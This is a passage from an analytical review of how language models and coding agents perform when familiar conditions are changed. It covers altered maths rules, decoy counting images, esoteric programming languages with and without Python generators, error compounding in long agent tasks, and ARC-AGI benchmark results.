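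The researchers had used reinforcement learning on ordinary mathematics to train two versions of Qwen2.5, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Between the ordinary and altered problems, accuracy fell from 64.2 to 36.0 per cent in the smaller model and from 74.8 to 41.2 per cent in the larger. The larger model did better on both sets, but its gap was wider in percentage points (34 against 28), ratio of error rates (2.3 against 1.8) and difference in log-odds (1.44 against 1.16). The altered problems came from only some of the ordinary ones, so the two sets may not be equally hard. Faulty problems probably explain only a few points of the gap, since three doctoral students who checked 50 of the altered problems judged about 95 per cent of them solvable.

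The model scored 41 per cent, with an answer counted as correct only if it applied the false rule. A model that could only recite would not have scored that high, so Chen and colleagues go too far in calling the result "definitive evidence" that the model recites knowledge and does not reason flexibly.

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. Ian McKenzie and colleagues published the eleven winning tasks in *Inverse Scaling* (2023). One task, which was close to a counterfactual task, redefined familiar symbols, for example by setting π to 462 and asking for its first digit. Larger models were more likely to answer 3. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google then ran the eleven tasks on a bigger model, PaLM with 540 billion parameters. Accuracy still declined steadily with size on only four tasks, while on six it fell at first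 and then rose again. A trend across small models can therefore reverse in larger ones, which is a reason not to extrapolate far from models with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

The closest result to inverse scaling in current work is a gap that widens while accuracy improves. In *DecoyCount*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked models to count objects in 1,586 pictures that each contain a tempting wrong answer, such as the number 24 printed on a package of six bottles. They asked each question once plainly and once with a hint about the trap, such as an instruction to ignore numbers written in the image. Their gap is accuracy with the hint minus accuracy without it. It measures how often a model can follow the right procedure when told to but does not choose it unprompted. It is not a counterfactual gap, because the counting task is the same with and without the hint.

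| Qwen3.5 model | Without hint (%) | With hint (%) | Gap (points) | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 14.1 | 22.9 | 8.8 | 0.60 |
| 27 billion parameters | 19.4 | 32.7 | 13.4 | 0.71 |

The larger model was more accurate in both cases, and its gap was 4.5 points wider. Part of this widening is expected when scores rise from such a low level. Even if the difference in log-odds had stayed at 0.60, the gap would have grown to about 11 or 12 points. The rest suggests that size helped the model carry out a procedure somewhat more than it helped the model choose one. The errors are consistent with this, as the share of wrong answers that matched a planted decoy rose from 51 to 63 per cent.

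Recent frontier models still show the same kind of failure. GPT-6 Astra was the most accurate of the six models that Zhang and colleagues compared, scoring 43 per cent without hints, and it also gained the most from hints, 22 points. These figures are hard to apply to other settings for two reasons. The researchers kept only pictures that three frontier models had all miscounted without a hint, so the low scores are weak evidence about ordinary counting. Some of the questions without hints are also ambiguous, because a person asked how many CDs "there are" might wonder whether a reflection counts. When the researchers changed "are there" to "are visible", the accuracy of Gemini 3.8 Flash rose from 33 to 40 per cent. A hint to avoid a trap may therefore clarify what the questioner wants.

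### The effect of reasoning training

Results on program puzzles by Vashishtha and colleagues roughly separate the effect of model size from that of reasoning training. A model is given a short program and its output, and must infer a hidden value and then work out what the output would have been for a different input. The puzzles don't change any default condition, so they are only indirect evidence about counterfactual gaps. The hardest set used while-loops, which repeat a step until some condition fails. Qwen2.5 answered 6.2 per cent of these exactly right with 32 billion parameters and 9.0 per cent with 72 billion. Two reasoning models with 32 billion parameters did far better. QwQ-32B reached 58.5 per cent, and a version of Qwen that DeepSeek had trained on the written reasoning of its R1 model reached 63.1 per cent.

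More than doubling the model size thus came with a gain of 3 points, while reasoning training came with a gain of over 50. The second gain includes the effect of thinking time, because reasoning models write much more before they answer. The researchers also had OpenAI's o4-mini grade the models' written work. Larger Qwen2.5 models calculated more accurately but were not consistently better at the strategy of inferring the hidden value first. On three of the four sets, the 7-billion-parameter model got a higher strategy grade than the 32-billion-parameter model.

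Vashishtha and colleagues then trained small models on such puzzles, using only short programs with if-else branches. One group learned by imitating a stronger model's worked solutions, and the other by reinforcement learning that rewarded exactly correct answers. The figures show the percentage of puzzles that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 answered exactly right.

| Test programs | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement |
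|---|---|---|---|
| Short if-else branches, as in training | 13.9 | 59.0 | 67.8 |
| Longer if-else branches | 28.2 | 41.7 | 58.3 |
| Several hidden values | 17.9 | 23.3 | 36.3 |
| While-loops | 3.3 | 2.1 | 8.1 |

Reinforcement carried over better than imitation, and it also improved accuracy on word problems in ordinary English, which imitation did not. But the gain shrank as the test programs grew less like those in training, from 54 points on familiar programs to 5 on while-loops. Training raised every score in the last column but also created a wide gap between familiar and unfamiliar programs, so a developer who measured progress by that gap alone would wrongly conclude that the model had got worse.

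Evidence from multiple-choice exams also suggests that training matters more than size. Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning*, replaced the right option with "None of the other answers", so that a model could no longer pick the option it associated with the question and had to rule out the others. Across 16 models, accuracy dropped by 10 to 93 per cent. Size did not reliably predict the drop, but recent models with reasoning training lost substantially less accuracy. These models differ in many respects besides size and reasoning training, so the comparison is weaker evidence than one between versions of a single model. The result agrees with the earlier finding that o1 had almost no gap on ciphers and acronyms where older models had large ones.

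Both models in the test of false mathematical rules had reasoning training, but Chen and colleagues do not report scores on the altered problems from before that training. The test therefore cannot show whether the training narrowed or widened the gap.

### The effect of thinking time

Thinking time is the easiest of the three to isolate, because researchers can vary it while keeping the model fixed. Zhang and colleagues varied it on their counting questions with Qwen3.8 FlashNext, which can answer at once or after a limited amount of written thought.

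| Limit on thinking (tokens) | Without hint (%) | With hint (%) | Gap (points) | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No thinking | 12.7 | 21.6 | 9.0 | 0.64 |
| 1,920 | 18.9 | 36.9 | 18.1 | 0.92 |
| 6,048 | 25.0 | 44.9 | 19.8 | 0.89 |
| 30,000 | 26.3 | 48.0 | 21.7 | 0.95 |
| No limit | 27.2 | 48.0 | 20.8 | 0.90 |

The first 1,920 tokens of thinking doubled the gap. The gap also widened in log-odds, so a floor effect doesn't fully explain the increase. Further thinking raised both scores, but the difference in log-odds stayed at about 0.9. Overall, thinking added 26 points with the hint and 15 without it.

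Something similar happens with findings that defy intuition. Yanjie He (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, asked four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, about the measured effects of 40 real policies. One was a fine for parents who picked their children up late from daycare, which made lateness more common. On questions where the model had to predict the direction of the effect, asking for step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 27 points when the finding matched common expectations and by 14 when it contradicted them. Average accuracy across all five prompt styles was nearly the same for both kinds of finding, at 68 and 69 per cent, so neither kind was much harder overall. The comparison covers only 13 expected and 8 unexpected findings. The author classified them, and human annotators agreed only fairly well on the classification.

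These results seem to conflict with those from the shuffled-alphabet puzzles, where greater reasoning effort brought GPT-5.4 to 99 per cent on the one-step version. The difference may be that the puzzles give the new alphabet in full, so the model knows what has changed and has to apply it. In the plain counting questions and the policy cases, the prompt does not warn the model that its usual approach will mislead it. If this explanation is right, extra reasoning helps more with applying a stated condition than with noticing that a habit does not fit. No experiment has directly varied whether the prompt states the change, so this remains a conjecture.

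### Which claim the data support

Successive models differ in size, training and thinking time, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of any one of these, but forecasters often have little else to go on. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026), GPT-3.5 proposed illegal moves in 74.7 per cent of positions, GPT-4o in 41.5 per cent and GPT-5 in 33.8 per cent. Every version made the fewest illegal moves in familiar kinds of position and the most in positions unlike those in ordinary games. Improvement also slowed, though two steps are too few to establish a trend. A standard measure of how much worse a move is than the best one available fell by 33 per cent from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o and by 14 per cent from GPT-4o to GPT-5.

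Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the eleven original tasks on the frontier models of 2026. Without this most direct comparison with 2023, any conclusion has to rest on tests that differ in what they change.

The best-supported claim is that recent models have small gaps, or none that the tests can detect, when the task is short, the prompt states the changed condition, and the model can reason before answering. This was true of o1 on the easier cipher and acronym tasks and of GPT-5.4 on one-step letter puzzles. It was true of GPT-5.4-Mini even without step-by-step prompting when the model only had to read a single altered cell. A 2023 forecast that such gaps would stay as wide as GPT-4's would have been wrong.

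There is also good evidence that gaps return when the right answer conflicts with something a model has learned, as with altered facts about football clubs or false rules for counting divisors. The evidence that longer problems alone bring gaps back is weaker. Longer problems lowered accuracy in base 7, but Liu and colleagues' averages do not isolate the effect of the base, and most of the ContraTable models had their widest gap at the middle level. Reasoning training looks like the most promising way to narrow gaps. Larger models have mostly been more accurate on both the standard and counterfactual versions of tasks, but their gaps are not clearly smaller. The models in these size comparisons had at most 27 billion parameters, so this may not hold for frontier models.

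A decisive test would compare models of several sizes from one family, with and without reasoning training, each at several thinking limits. It would need newly invented conditions, hard problems and many more questions than the tests so far. Distinguishing an error rate of 1 per cent from one of 2 per cent with reasonable confidence takes about 2,300 questions under each condition, whereas ContraTable has between 61 and 79 at each level.

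## Whether models adapt by general skill or by translating back to the familiar

A model that adds correctly in base 9 may be using a procedure that works in any base, or it may be converting both numbers to decimal, adding them and converting the sum back. Both methods give the right answer, so accuracy alone doesn't show which one the model used, but they would fail in different situations. Conversion works only if the task has a familiar version and the model can convert to it correctly and has room for the extra steps.

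Two studies from the research group Lossfunk, with overlapping authors and the same programming problems, bear on this difference. In one, models had to write programs in rarely used languages, and nearly all their attempts failed. In the other, models could save files and run code, and the best models solved almost every problem, largely by writing Python programs that generated the unfamiliar code.

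### Familiar problems in unfamiliar languages

Sharma and Chopra (2026) wrote 80 short programming problems for *EsoLang-Bench*, from adding two integers to converting Roman numerals. A program must pass six tests to solve a problem. The best models solved all 80 in Python and JavaScript. The researchers then asked for solutions in five esoteric languages, which are deliberately strange and have almost no practical use. All five are Turing-complete, so any computation possible in Python is also possible in them. The algorithm therefore stays the same, and only the language changes.

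Brainfuck, the best known of the five, has only eight commands, each a single character. They act on a row of memory cells that hold numbers from 0 to 255. In Python, a program that adds two numbers typed on one line is short:

```
a, b = input().split()
print(int(a) + int(b))
```

A first attempt in Brainfuck might look like this:

```
,>,[<+>-]<.
```

The first comma reads one typed character into the current cell, `>` moves to the next cell, and the second comma reads another character there. The bracketed part repeats until the second cell reaches zero, each time adding 1 to the first cell and subtracting 1 from the second. Then `<` returns to the first cell and the full stop prints it.

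If someone types 23, this program prints the letter "e". Computers store typed characters as code numbers, 50 for "2" and 51 for "3", and the sum, 101, is the code for "e". Subtracting 48 before printing would give the correct answer, 5. But the tests include −3 plus 10 and 999 plus 1, so a full solution must also handle spaces, minus signs and numbers too large for one cell. Sharma and Chopra reproduce a run in which a model's first answer to this problem was the eleven-character program above.

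They gave the models full documentation for each language and tried five prompting strategies:

- the documentation alone
- the documentation and three solved examples
- up to five rounds of revision, in which the model saw what its program had printed and what it should have printed
- the same rounds with a second model as critic
- a division of the work between a planner, a coder and a critic

The best result in any language was nine problems solved out of 80 (11.2 per cent), achieved by revision without a critic. No model solved any problem above the easiest of the four difficulty levels.

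Solved examples raised accuracy by only 0.8 points on average, far less than worked sums had helped GPT-4 in base 9. In an abstract for ICLR 2026, *EsoLang-Bench* infers that examples in a prompt mainly activate what a model already knows. *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages*, a 2025 workshop paper that tested four other languages, offers some support. According to Sharma and Chopra, examples there raised accuracy from 16.7 to 30.8 per cent in Pyth, which derives from Python. Examples may help most when they connect a new language to a familiar one, but the two studies differ in too many ways for a firm comparison.

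### Rare languages or hard ones

Nobody outside the companies that train models can count how much Brainfuck is in the training data, so Sharma and Chopra instead counted the public GitHub projects tagged with each language.

| Language | Form of a program | Tagged projects | Best score without tools (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Ordinary code | 684,596 | 100 |
| Brainfuck | Eight symbols acting on a row of cells | 2,028 | 6.2 |
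| Whitespace | Only spaces, tabs and line breaks | 125 | 0 |
| Befunge-98 | A grid that the program moves across in four directions | 86 | 11.2 |
| Unlambda | Functions applied to functions, without variables | 25 | 1.2 |
| Shakespeare | A play whose dialogue does the computing | 11 | 2.5 |

Python has about 340 times as many tagged projects as Brainfuck and over 60,000 times as many as Shakespeare. The first version of the paper, from March 2026, used different counts and put the ratios between 1,000 and 100,000. In that version, Sharma and Chopra also took the low scores as a sign that success in ordinary languages increasingly reflects memorisation instead of genuine reasoning.

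These languages are hard by design, which could explain the low scores. The researchers reply that models have won medals at mathematical olympiads and discovered new algorithms, so difficulty alone does not push them down to single digits. That would answer a complaint that the problems are too hard, but the models had already solved them in Python. It doesn't address the complaint that any program is laborious to write in Brainfuck, even for someone who knows the language perfectly. One of the researchers wrote solutions to most of the problems using the same documentation, which shows that they are possible but not how difficult they are, and there is no human comparison.

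Within the table, a language's rarity also predicts scores poorly. Whitespace has more projects than Befunge-98, Unlambda or Shakespeare, yet it is the only language in which no model solved anything. Sharma and Chopra accept that, to support a causal claim, researchers would need to invent a language of matched complexity and control how much of it a model saw in training.

### The same problems with files and an interpreter

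In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) ran six models as agents on the same problems in June. They left out Unlambda because its interpreter, the program that runs the code, was too slow. Each agent worked through all 80 problems in order, with a short reference card for the language. It could run its programs without limit and save files to reuse on later problems. It had three submissions per problem, and after each one it saw how many of the six hidden tests it had passed, but not what the tests were.

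| Agent | Whitespace (%) | Shakespeare (%) | Befunge-98 (%) | Brainfuck (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning effort | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 | 99.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 87.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 86.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 15.0 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 6.3 | 32.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 24.7 |
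| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 11.3 |

Performance in familiar conditions would not have predicted these differences. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real faults in Python projects, all six agents score between 73 and 80 per cent. Kimi K2.5 trails Opus 4.6 by less than three points on that test, but by 76 points here. Other coding tests separate the six agents more widely, by 33 points on one and 44 on another.

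The models' earlier score of zero on Whitespace reflected, in large part, an auxiliary demand: they had to produce text with nothing visible in it. Without tools, they kept adding visible characters such as code-block markers, even when the prompt forbade it, and any such character ruined the program. When models could use a script to write the invisible characters, even Haiku solved 65 of the 80 problems, so much of the original failure was not an inability to work out the program. Brainfuck was the hardest language for most of the agents, although it has by far the most public code of the four.

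Access to an interpreter does not explain the whole improvement. The project page for *EsoLang-Bench* reports that two earlier agents, Codex and Claude Code, did about twice as well as prompting alone, but the best Brainfuck score was only 13.8 per cent. Those agents ran on older models and under different rules, so it is unclear how much of the later improvement came from the models. Comparing GPT-5.4 with and without tools across the two studies is also unreliable, because the May version of the first paper lists the same scores for GPT-5.4 that the March version lists for GPT-5.2.

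### Programs that write the program

The strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate code in the unfamiliar languages, Brainfuck and Befunge-98, instead of writing it directly. Nothing in the prompt suggested this technique, which is called metaprogramming.

According to the logs, Opus 4.6 switched to this method on the fourth Brainfuck problem, which was to add two integers. It had written the first three programs by hand, and the longest was 115 characters. Its 1,884-character handwritten program for addition failed. Opus then wrote a small Python library to generate Brainfuck, and the library's 24,500-character program passed all six tests. Opus used the library for the rest of the session. In Whitespace, it had built a generator before attempting the first problem.

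A generator helps because it keeps track of details that a Brainfuck programmer would otherwise have to remember. In Python, the agent can name each cell, record which cell the program is at, and define an operation once. For example, copying a number takes one line in Python. Brainfuck has no copy command, so the program must empty the cell into two others and then refill it from one of them. Someone writing by hand has to get that sequence right every time, including the number of moves from the program's current cell.

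Sharma and colleagues then forbade the two strongest agents from using generators. They also tried requiring languages other than Python. These are the numbers of Brainfuck problems solved, out of 80.

| Agent | Python generator | JavaScript generator | Rust generator | No generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 79 | 77 | 79 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64 | 63 | 55 | 27 |

The ban on translation cut the number of problems the agents solved by more than half, and their scores in Befunge-98 also fell sharply. The researchers enforced the ban by removing the agents' access to the command line, which agents can also use for other things, such as running many tests at once. Some of the drop may come from losing these other uses. Both agents still solved about a third of the problems by writing Brainfuck directly.

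### Knowing the method and being able to use it

Weaker agents might have failed only because they never thought of writing a generator. To test this, Sharma and colleagues gave three of them written advice drawn from the strong agents' sessions. It told them to treat Python as a compiler, a program that translates code from one language into another, and to store large numbers digit by digit. In another condition, the agents also received ready-made helper code, but no solved problems. The table shows the number of problems solved out of 80.

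| Agent | Brainfuck: no help | Advice | Advice and code | Befunge-98: no help | Advice | Advice and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Advice made almost no difference. With the helper code, Sonnet matched Opus in Brainfuck and GPT-5.4 mini came close, while Haiku gained very little. The researchers conclude that the mid-performing agents could use a translator but could not build a reliable one. That seems right for Brainfuck, where the code supplied the hardest parts to get right, including decimal arithmetic and printing numbers. But this left the agents with less of the problem to solve, so their new scores don't measure how well they adapt unaided.

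The Befunge-98 result needs a different explanation, because the only program supplied for that language was a simulator, which runs Befunge-98 code but does not generate it. With the simulator, GPT-5.4 mini went from solving 11 problems to solving 64, although it already had unlimited use of an official interpreter. Perhaps a simulator written in Python was easier to modify, or to call from a script that tries many inputs. A better way to check its work seems to have helped this agent about as much in Befunge-98 as a ready-made translator did in Brainfuck.

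### Two readings of translation

Translation can itself be seen as a general skill. People don't usually consider programmers less skilled for writing in a convenient language and letting a compiler produce the machine's instructions. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that notebooks and similar aids can be part of a person's thinking. Sharma and colleagues use this idea to label what their agents did, but don't claim that it explains how models think.

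The generators support this reading. An agent can't write a correct copy operation for Brainfuck without understanding what Brainfuck's commands do, so the generator contains an accurate account of the unfamiliar language. GPT-5.4 and Opus, which come from different companies, built generators with much the same structure. The Shakespeare results also support it. Generators were not the main strategy there, and GPT-5.4 still solved every problem, although the language has only eleven tagged projects. Shakespeare is an easier case than Brainfuck, though, because it has variables and commands for reading and printing whole numbers.

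On the opposite reading, the agents still depend heavily on the default. GPT-5.4 could express nearly every solution through Python but only about a third directly in Brainfuck. Changing the generator's language to JavaScript or Rust doesn't count against this reading, because models know those languages well too. The strategy of generating Brainfuck from another language may also be less original than it looks. Hobbyists have long written programs that do this, and Sharma and colleagues do not claim that the agents had never seen such code.

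Results from the ban on generators don't show which of these readings is right. Even a person who understood Brainfuck completely would struggle to write 24,500 characters of it by hand, so the agents may have failed because of the labour, not because they lacked understanding. A fairer test would use a newly invented language that is about as convenient as Python but has different rules. Agents that wrote it directly and did as well as in Python would show abstract competence in programming. If they still did much better by going through Python, their skill would look more default-specific. Researchers could also require agents to write the generator itself in an unfamiliar language, to test whether they can build translators with unfamiliar tools.

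Until someone runs such tests, the most reasonable view is that the strongest agents have a general ability to build translations from unfamiliar rules to familiar ones, and a weaker ability to work directly under the unfamiliar rules. A forecast of what agents will accomplish can count the ability to translate as real capability, unless the model will have to answer without tools or without time to build them.

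### Changes that can be mapped back

Wu and colleagues anticipated part of this problem in 2023. They distinguished superficial changes that a model can undo, such as swapping "dogs" for "headphones", from changes it has to understand to do the task. They put changes to number bases and list numbering in the second group.

Suppose Python numbered list positions from 1. Subtracting 1 from every number in square brackets would correctly translate most programs back into ordinary Python, but not all, because Python also uses square brackets for dictionaries, which store values under labels instead of positions. If a dictionary holds a price under the label 3, subtracting 1 looks up the wrong label. Recognising which programs the rule gets wrong requires understanding that the change applies to positions and not to labels.

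The distinction between general skill and translation is not sharp, because translating a task into a familiar form can itself require understanding the changed condition. Base 9 arithmetic can be converted to base 10, but the conversion requires knowing how bases work. Brainfuck is Turing-complete, so an exact translation from Python always exists, but substituting symbols won't produce it, and the model has to construct it from the rules of the language. It is more useful to ask how much of the changed condition a model must understand to translate correctly, which ranges from almost none for a word swap to nearly all for a Brainfuck generator.

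What a closed gap implies depends on how the model adapted. If the model undid a superficial change, its success is little evidence that it can handle other changes. If it built an exact translator from a description of the rules, it may well be able to do so again with another set of rules. A partial mapping, such as subtracting 1 from every position, is the most likely to mislead people who rely on the model, because it produces high scores on typical cases and errors on unusual ones.

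### What this kind of adaptation requires

In Brainfuck, Opus wrote a generator only after a submission had failed. That failure used up only one of its three attempts. In another session, looser rules let Opus return to problems it had skipped, and it solved several of the hardest ones on a second pass, after its library had grown. The agents also had a reference card that stated the new rules, an interpreter that showed what each program did, and a separate workspace where mistakes did no harm.

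Sharma and colleagues varied some of this help by limiting each problem to between 3 and 30 trial runs. Opus did better with more runs in both Brainfuck and Befunge-98, Sonnet benefited only in Befunge-98, and Haiku stayed near the bottom at every limit. In a stricter version, with at most three trial runs and a single submission, the agents ranked much the same but all scored lower, so even those that adapted best depended on feedback.

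More computation did not make up for the lack of a good method. Opus solved all of the first 20 Befunge-98 problems with about half as much output as Sonnet used. Building the library took effort early on but reduced the work on later problems, so an agent's average over a long session can hide how it did when the language was new to it.

Many real tasks offer similar conditions. A company's private configuration language may be missing from all training data, but an agent can read the manual, try something on a test copy and correct it. Results like GPT-5.4's 99.7 per cent are a good reason to expect strong agents to cope there. They are much weaker evidence about tasks where the first action has real consequences, such as sending a payment or deleting records in an unfamiliar system, or where the agent gets no sign that it has made a mistake, as may happen when it must judge whether an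 action is safe. Rehearsal can sometimes help in these cases, if the agent can build an accurate simulator of the setting.

For such cases, a forecaster would need the share of problems solved on the first submission, especially on the first few problems of a session, before the agent has had any failures to learn from. The headline scores are the wrong measure because they count a problem as solved if any of three submissions passes.

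## What the gap does and does not forecast about general capability

To turn a counterfactual gap into a forecast of how a model will do at real work, one has to know how often conditions change. If a share q of the cases is unfamiliar, then:

expected accuracy = (1 − q) × default accuracy + q × counterfactual accuracy

Expected accuracy equals the default accuracy minus q times the gap, where q is the share of cases that are unfamiliar. Suppose a hypothetical model is right 98 per cent of the time under default conditions and 60 per cent under unfamiliar ones, which make up 5 per cent of its cases. Its expected accuracy is 0.95 × 98 + 0.05 × 60 = 96.1 per cent, so a gap of 38 points lowers overall accuracy by less than 2 points.

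A small drop in accuracy per step has a larger effect when a task has many steps. If a task takes 20 steps, mistakes are independent, and any one mistake ruins the result, a model that gets 98 per cent of steps right completes 0.98²⁰, or 67 per cent, of its tasks. At 96.1 per cent per step, it completes 45 per cent.

### When agents check their work

An agent that writes code can run it, read the error message and try again, so a mistake need not ruin the result. Suppose an agent fixes 80 per cent of its mistakes before they do damage. The table shows the share of 20-step tasks it would complete.

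| Mistakes the agent fixes | All steps familiar (%) | 5% of steps unfamiliar (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67 | 45 |
| 80% of all mistakes | 92 | 86 |
| 80% in familiar steps, none in unfamiliar ones | 92 | 62 |

An agent that can recognise its mistakes in both familiar and unfamiliar steps avoids most of the loss from the gap. If it can recognise them only in familiar steps, it loses 30 points to the unfamiliar ones, more than the 22 lost by an agent that never checks. The agents that mastered Brainfuck had an interpreter and test results to expose their mistakes in that unfamiliar language, so they are closer to the agent that can check both kinds of step.

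Mistakes may not be independent either. If 5 per cent of tasks are unfamiliar throughout and the rest are familiar throughout, an agent that never checks completes 63 per cent of all tasks instead of 45, although its average accuracy per step is the same. Real failures do cluster in this way. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, reports on its results page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every run were a coin toss, an agent would succeed all six times on only one task in 64.

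What counts as a step is also unclear. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run of 98 actions in which only two, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person, changed anything outside the agent. Repeated failures can also stretch a task of 20 operations to 80, so a long run may result from errors rather than cause them. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), a test of 17 frontier agents, runs averaged 89 minutes under a 90-minute limit. Agents often failed despite getting many individual steps right, because they could not keep making progress, confirm that the work was complete or finish in time. Researchers rarely measure directly how success falls with length, as *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) points out, so the 20-step calculation is better for seeing which assumptions matter than for producing a number.

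### The puzzles of "The Illusion of Thinking"

Small errors that add up over many steps are also relevant to a well-known argument that reasoning models have a hard limit. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The procedure is the same for any stack, but n disks take 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models solved small stacks and failed completely beyond a certain size. Near that size they also began to write less reasoning, and giving them the algorithm hardly helped.

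A model's accuracy can collapse on larger puzzles even if it knows how to solve them. The Tower of Hanoi with ten disks takes 1,023 moves, and a model that gets 99.9 per cent of moves right would finish without an error only 36 per cent of the time. With 15 disks, which take 32,767 moves, it would practically never succeed.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that some Tower of Hanoi answers were too long for the models' output limits and that some versions of another puzzle, River Crossing, had no solution. Models succeeded with 15 disks when asked for a short program that prints the moves, though this is an easier task because many textbooks contain such a program. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) then repeated the tests in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They removed the length problem by asking for the Hanoi moves in small batches, but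 models still failed at around eight disks. When they used only solvable versions of River Crossing, models solved puzzles with over 100 pairs of travellers.

One of the Apple results is closer to a counterfactual gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. The Apple researchers suggested that River Crossing puzzles of that size are rare on the web. Neither output limits nor an unsolvable puzzle can explain this failure. But each move in River Crossing takes more search than a move in Hanoi, so the added difficulty might also explain the failure.

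The study is good evidence that the reasoning models of early 2025 were unreliable at carrying out long procedures without tools, but weak evidence of a limit on reasoning. As Quanta Magazine recounts, reasoning models were soon winning gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and an agent with a code interpreter would not need to write out the moves.

### Why the share of unfamiliar cases is seldom known

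A forecaster with access to a model's training data would still have to decide which differences make a case unfamiliar. The value of q depends on both the model and who supplies the cases.

*How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) illustrates this with the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a grid to put them in order. Bhatia trained a small language model from scratch on a million solutions to randomly scrambled boards. It solved 99.9 per cent of new random boards, but failed on a board one move from completion. When given a board that was already solved, it made moves and lost. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so the model had seen almost none of these easy cases.

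The weakness has no practical effect if a computer supplies random boards, because q is then about one in three million, but q is close to 1 if people supply boards they have nearly solved. The model also gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97 per cent, so low confidence could not be used to spot them. Larger models probably have a milder form of the weakness, because this one had learned nothing else. But a company that estimates q from past requests could likewise underestimate it, since people tend to give a model stranger work once it has done well on ordinary work.

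The counterfactual accuracy in the formula is uncertain too. A score of 60 per cent in base-9 arithmetic is weak evidence of accuracy on a newly designed tax form. The figure has to come from tests whose changes resemble those that occur in the work.

### The record on ARC-AGI

The strong version of the lasting-limit view holds that AI systems will remain unable to do some tasks that people learn quickly. Several years of results bear on this claim. Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles were a leading candidate for such tasks, because their designers intend each one to be new to the solver. The puzzles don't measure a counterfactual gap, since they have no default version to compare against.

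In ARC-AGI-2, the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to another grid. Each task was solved by at least two members of the public, according to *ARC Prize 2025*. The launch paper, *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025), reported a score of 3 per cent for OpenAI's o3. By December 2025, ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, had verified scores of 37.6 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 54 per cent for a system that used Gemini 3 Pro to refine its answers. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 95.8 per cent, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

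Winning scores in the annual competition, whose entrants must run their systems offline on limited hardware, rose similarly, from 24 per cent in 2025 to 91 per cent in 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). One entry with an open model scored 87 per cent on the public leaderboard. It used several independent agents to write and test programs, and another component to revise their answers. Its developer credits many complementary choices in design and training rather than a single breakthrough (Frieder, 2026, *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*).

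ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. The score compares the player's number of actions with a human baseline. At launch in March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported that frontier models scored under 1 per cent.

| Model | Standard setup (%) | Adapted setup (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | – |
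| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | – |

The standard setup is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises the history when it gets too long. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again after each action because the standard setup discarded its reasoning. Making both changes raised its score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on those games.

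Memory was therefore an auxiliary demand that accounted for part of the early failure. It can't explain the whole failure, because GPT-6 Astra scored far higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on the standard setup too. Raising GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort from low to the maximum increased its standard score from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent, but made almost no difference on the adapted setup, where it scored 98 per cent even at low effort. The model may have used the extra reasoning largely to reconstruct what it could otherwise have remembered.

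*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, also compares the model with about 500 members of the public. On the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after models could finish the games. The number of actions shows how much experience of a game a player needed, which Chollet's definition of intelligence takes into account. But the definition also counts a model's training, which is far more experience than any person has had.

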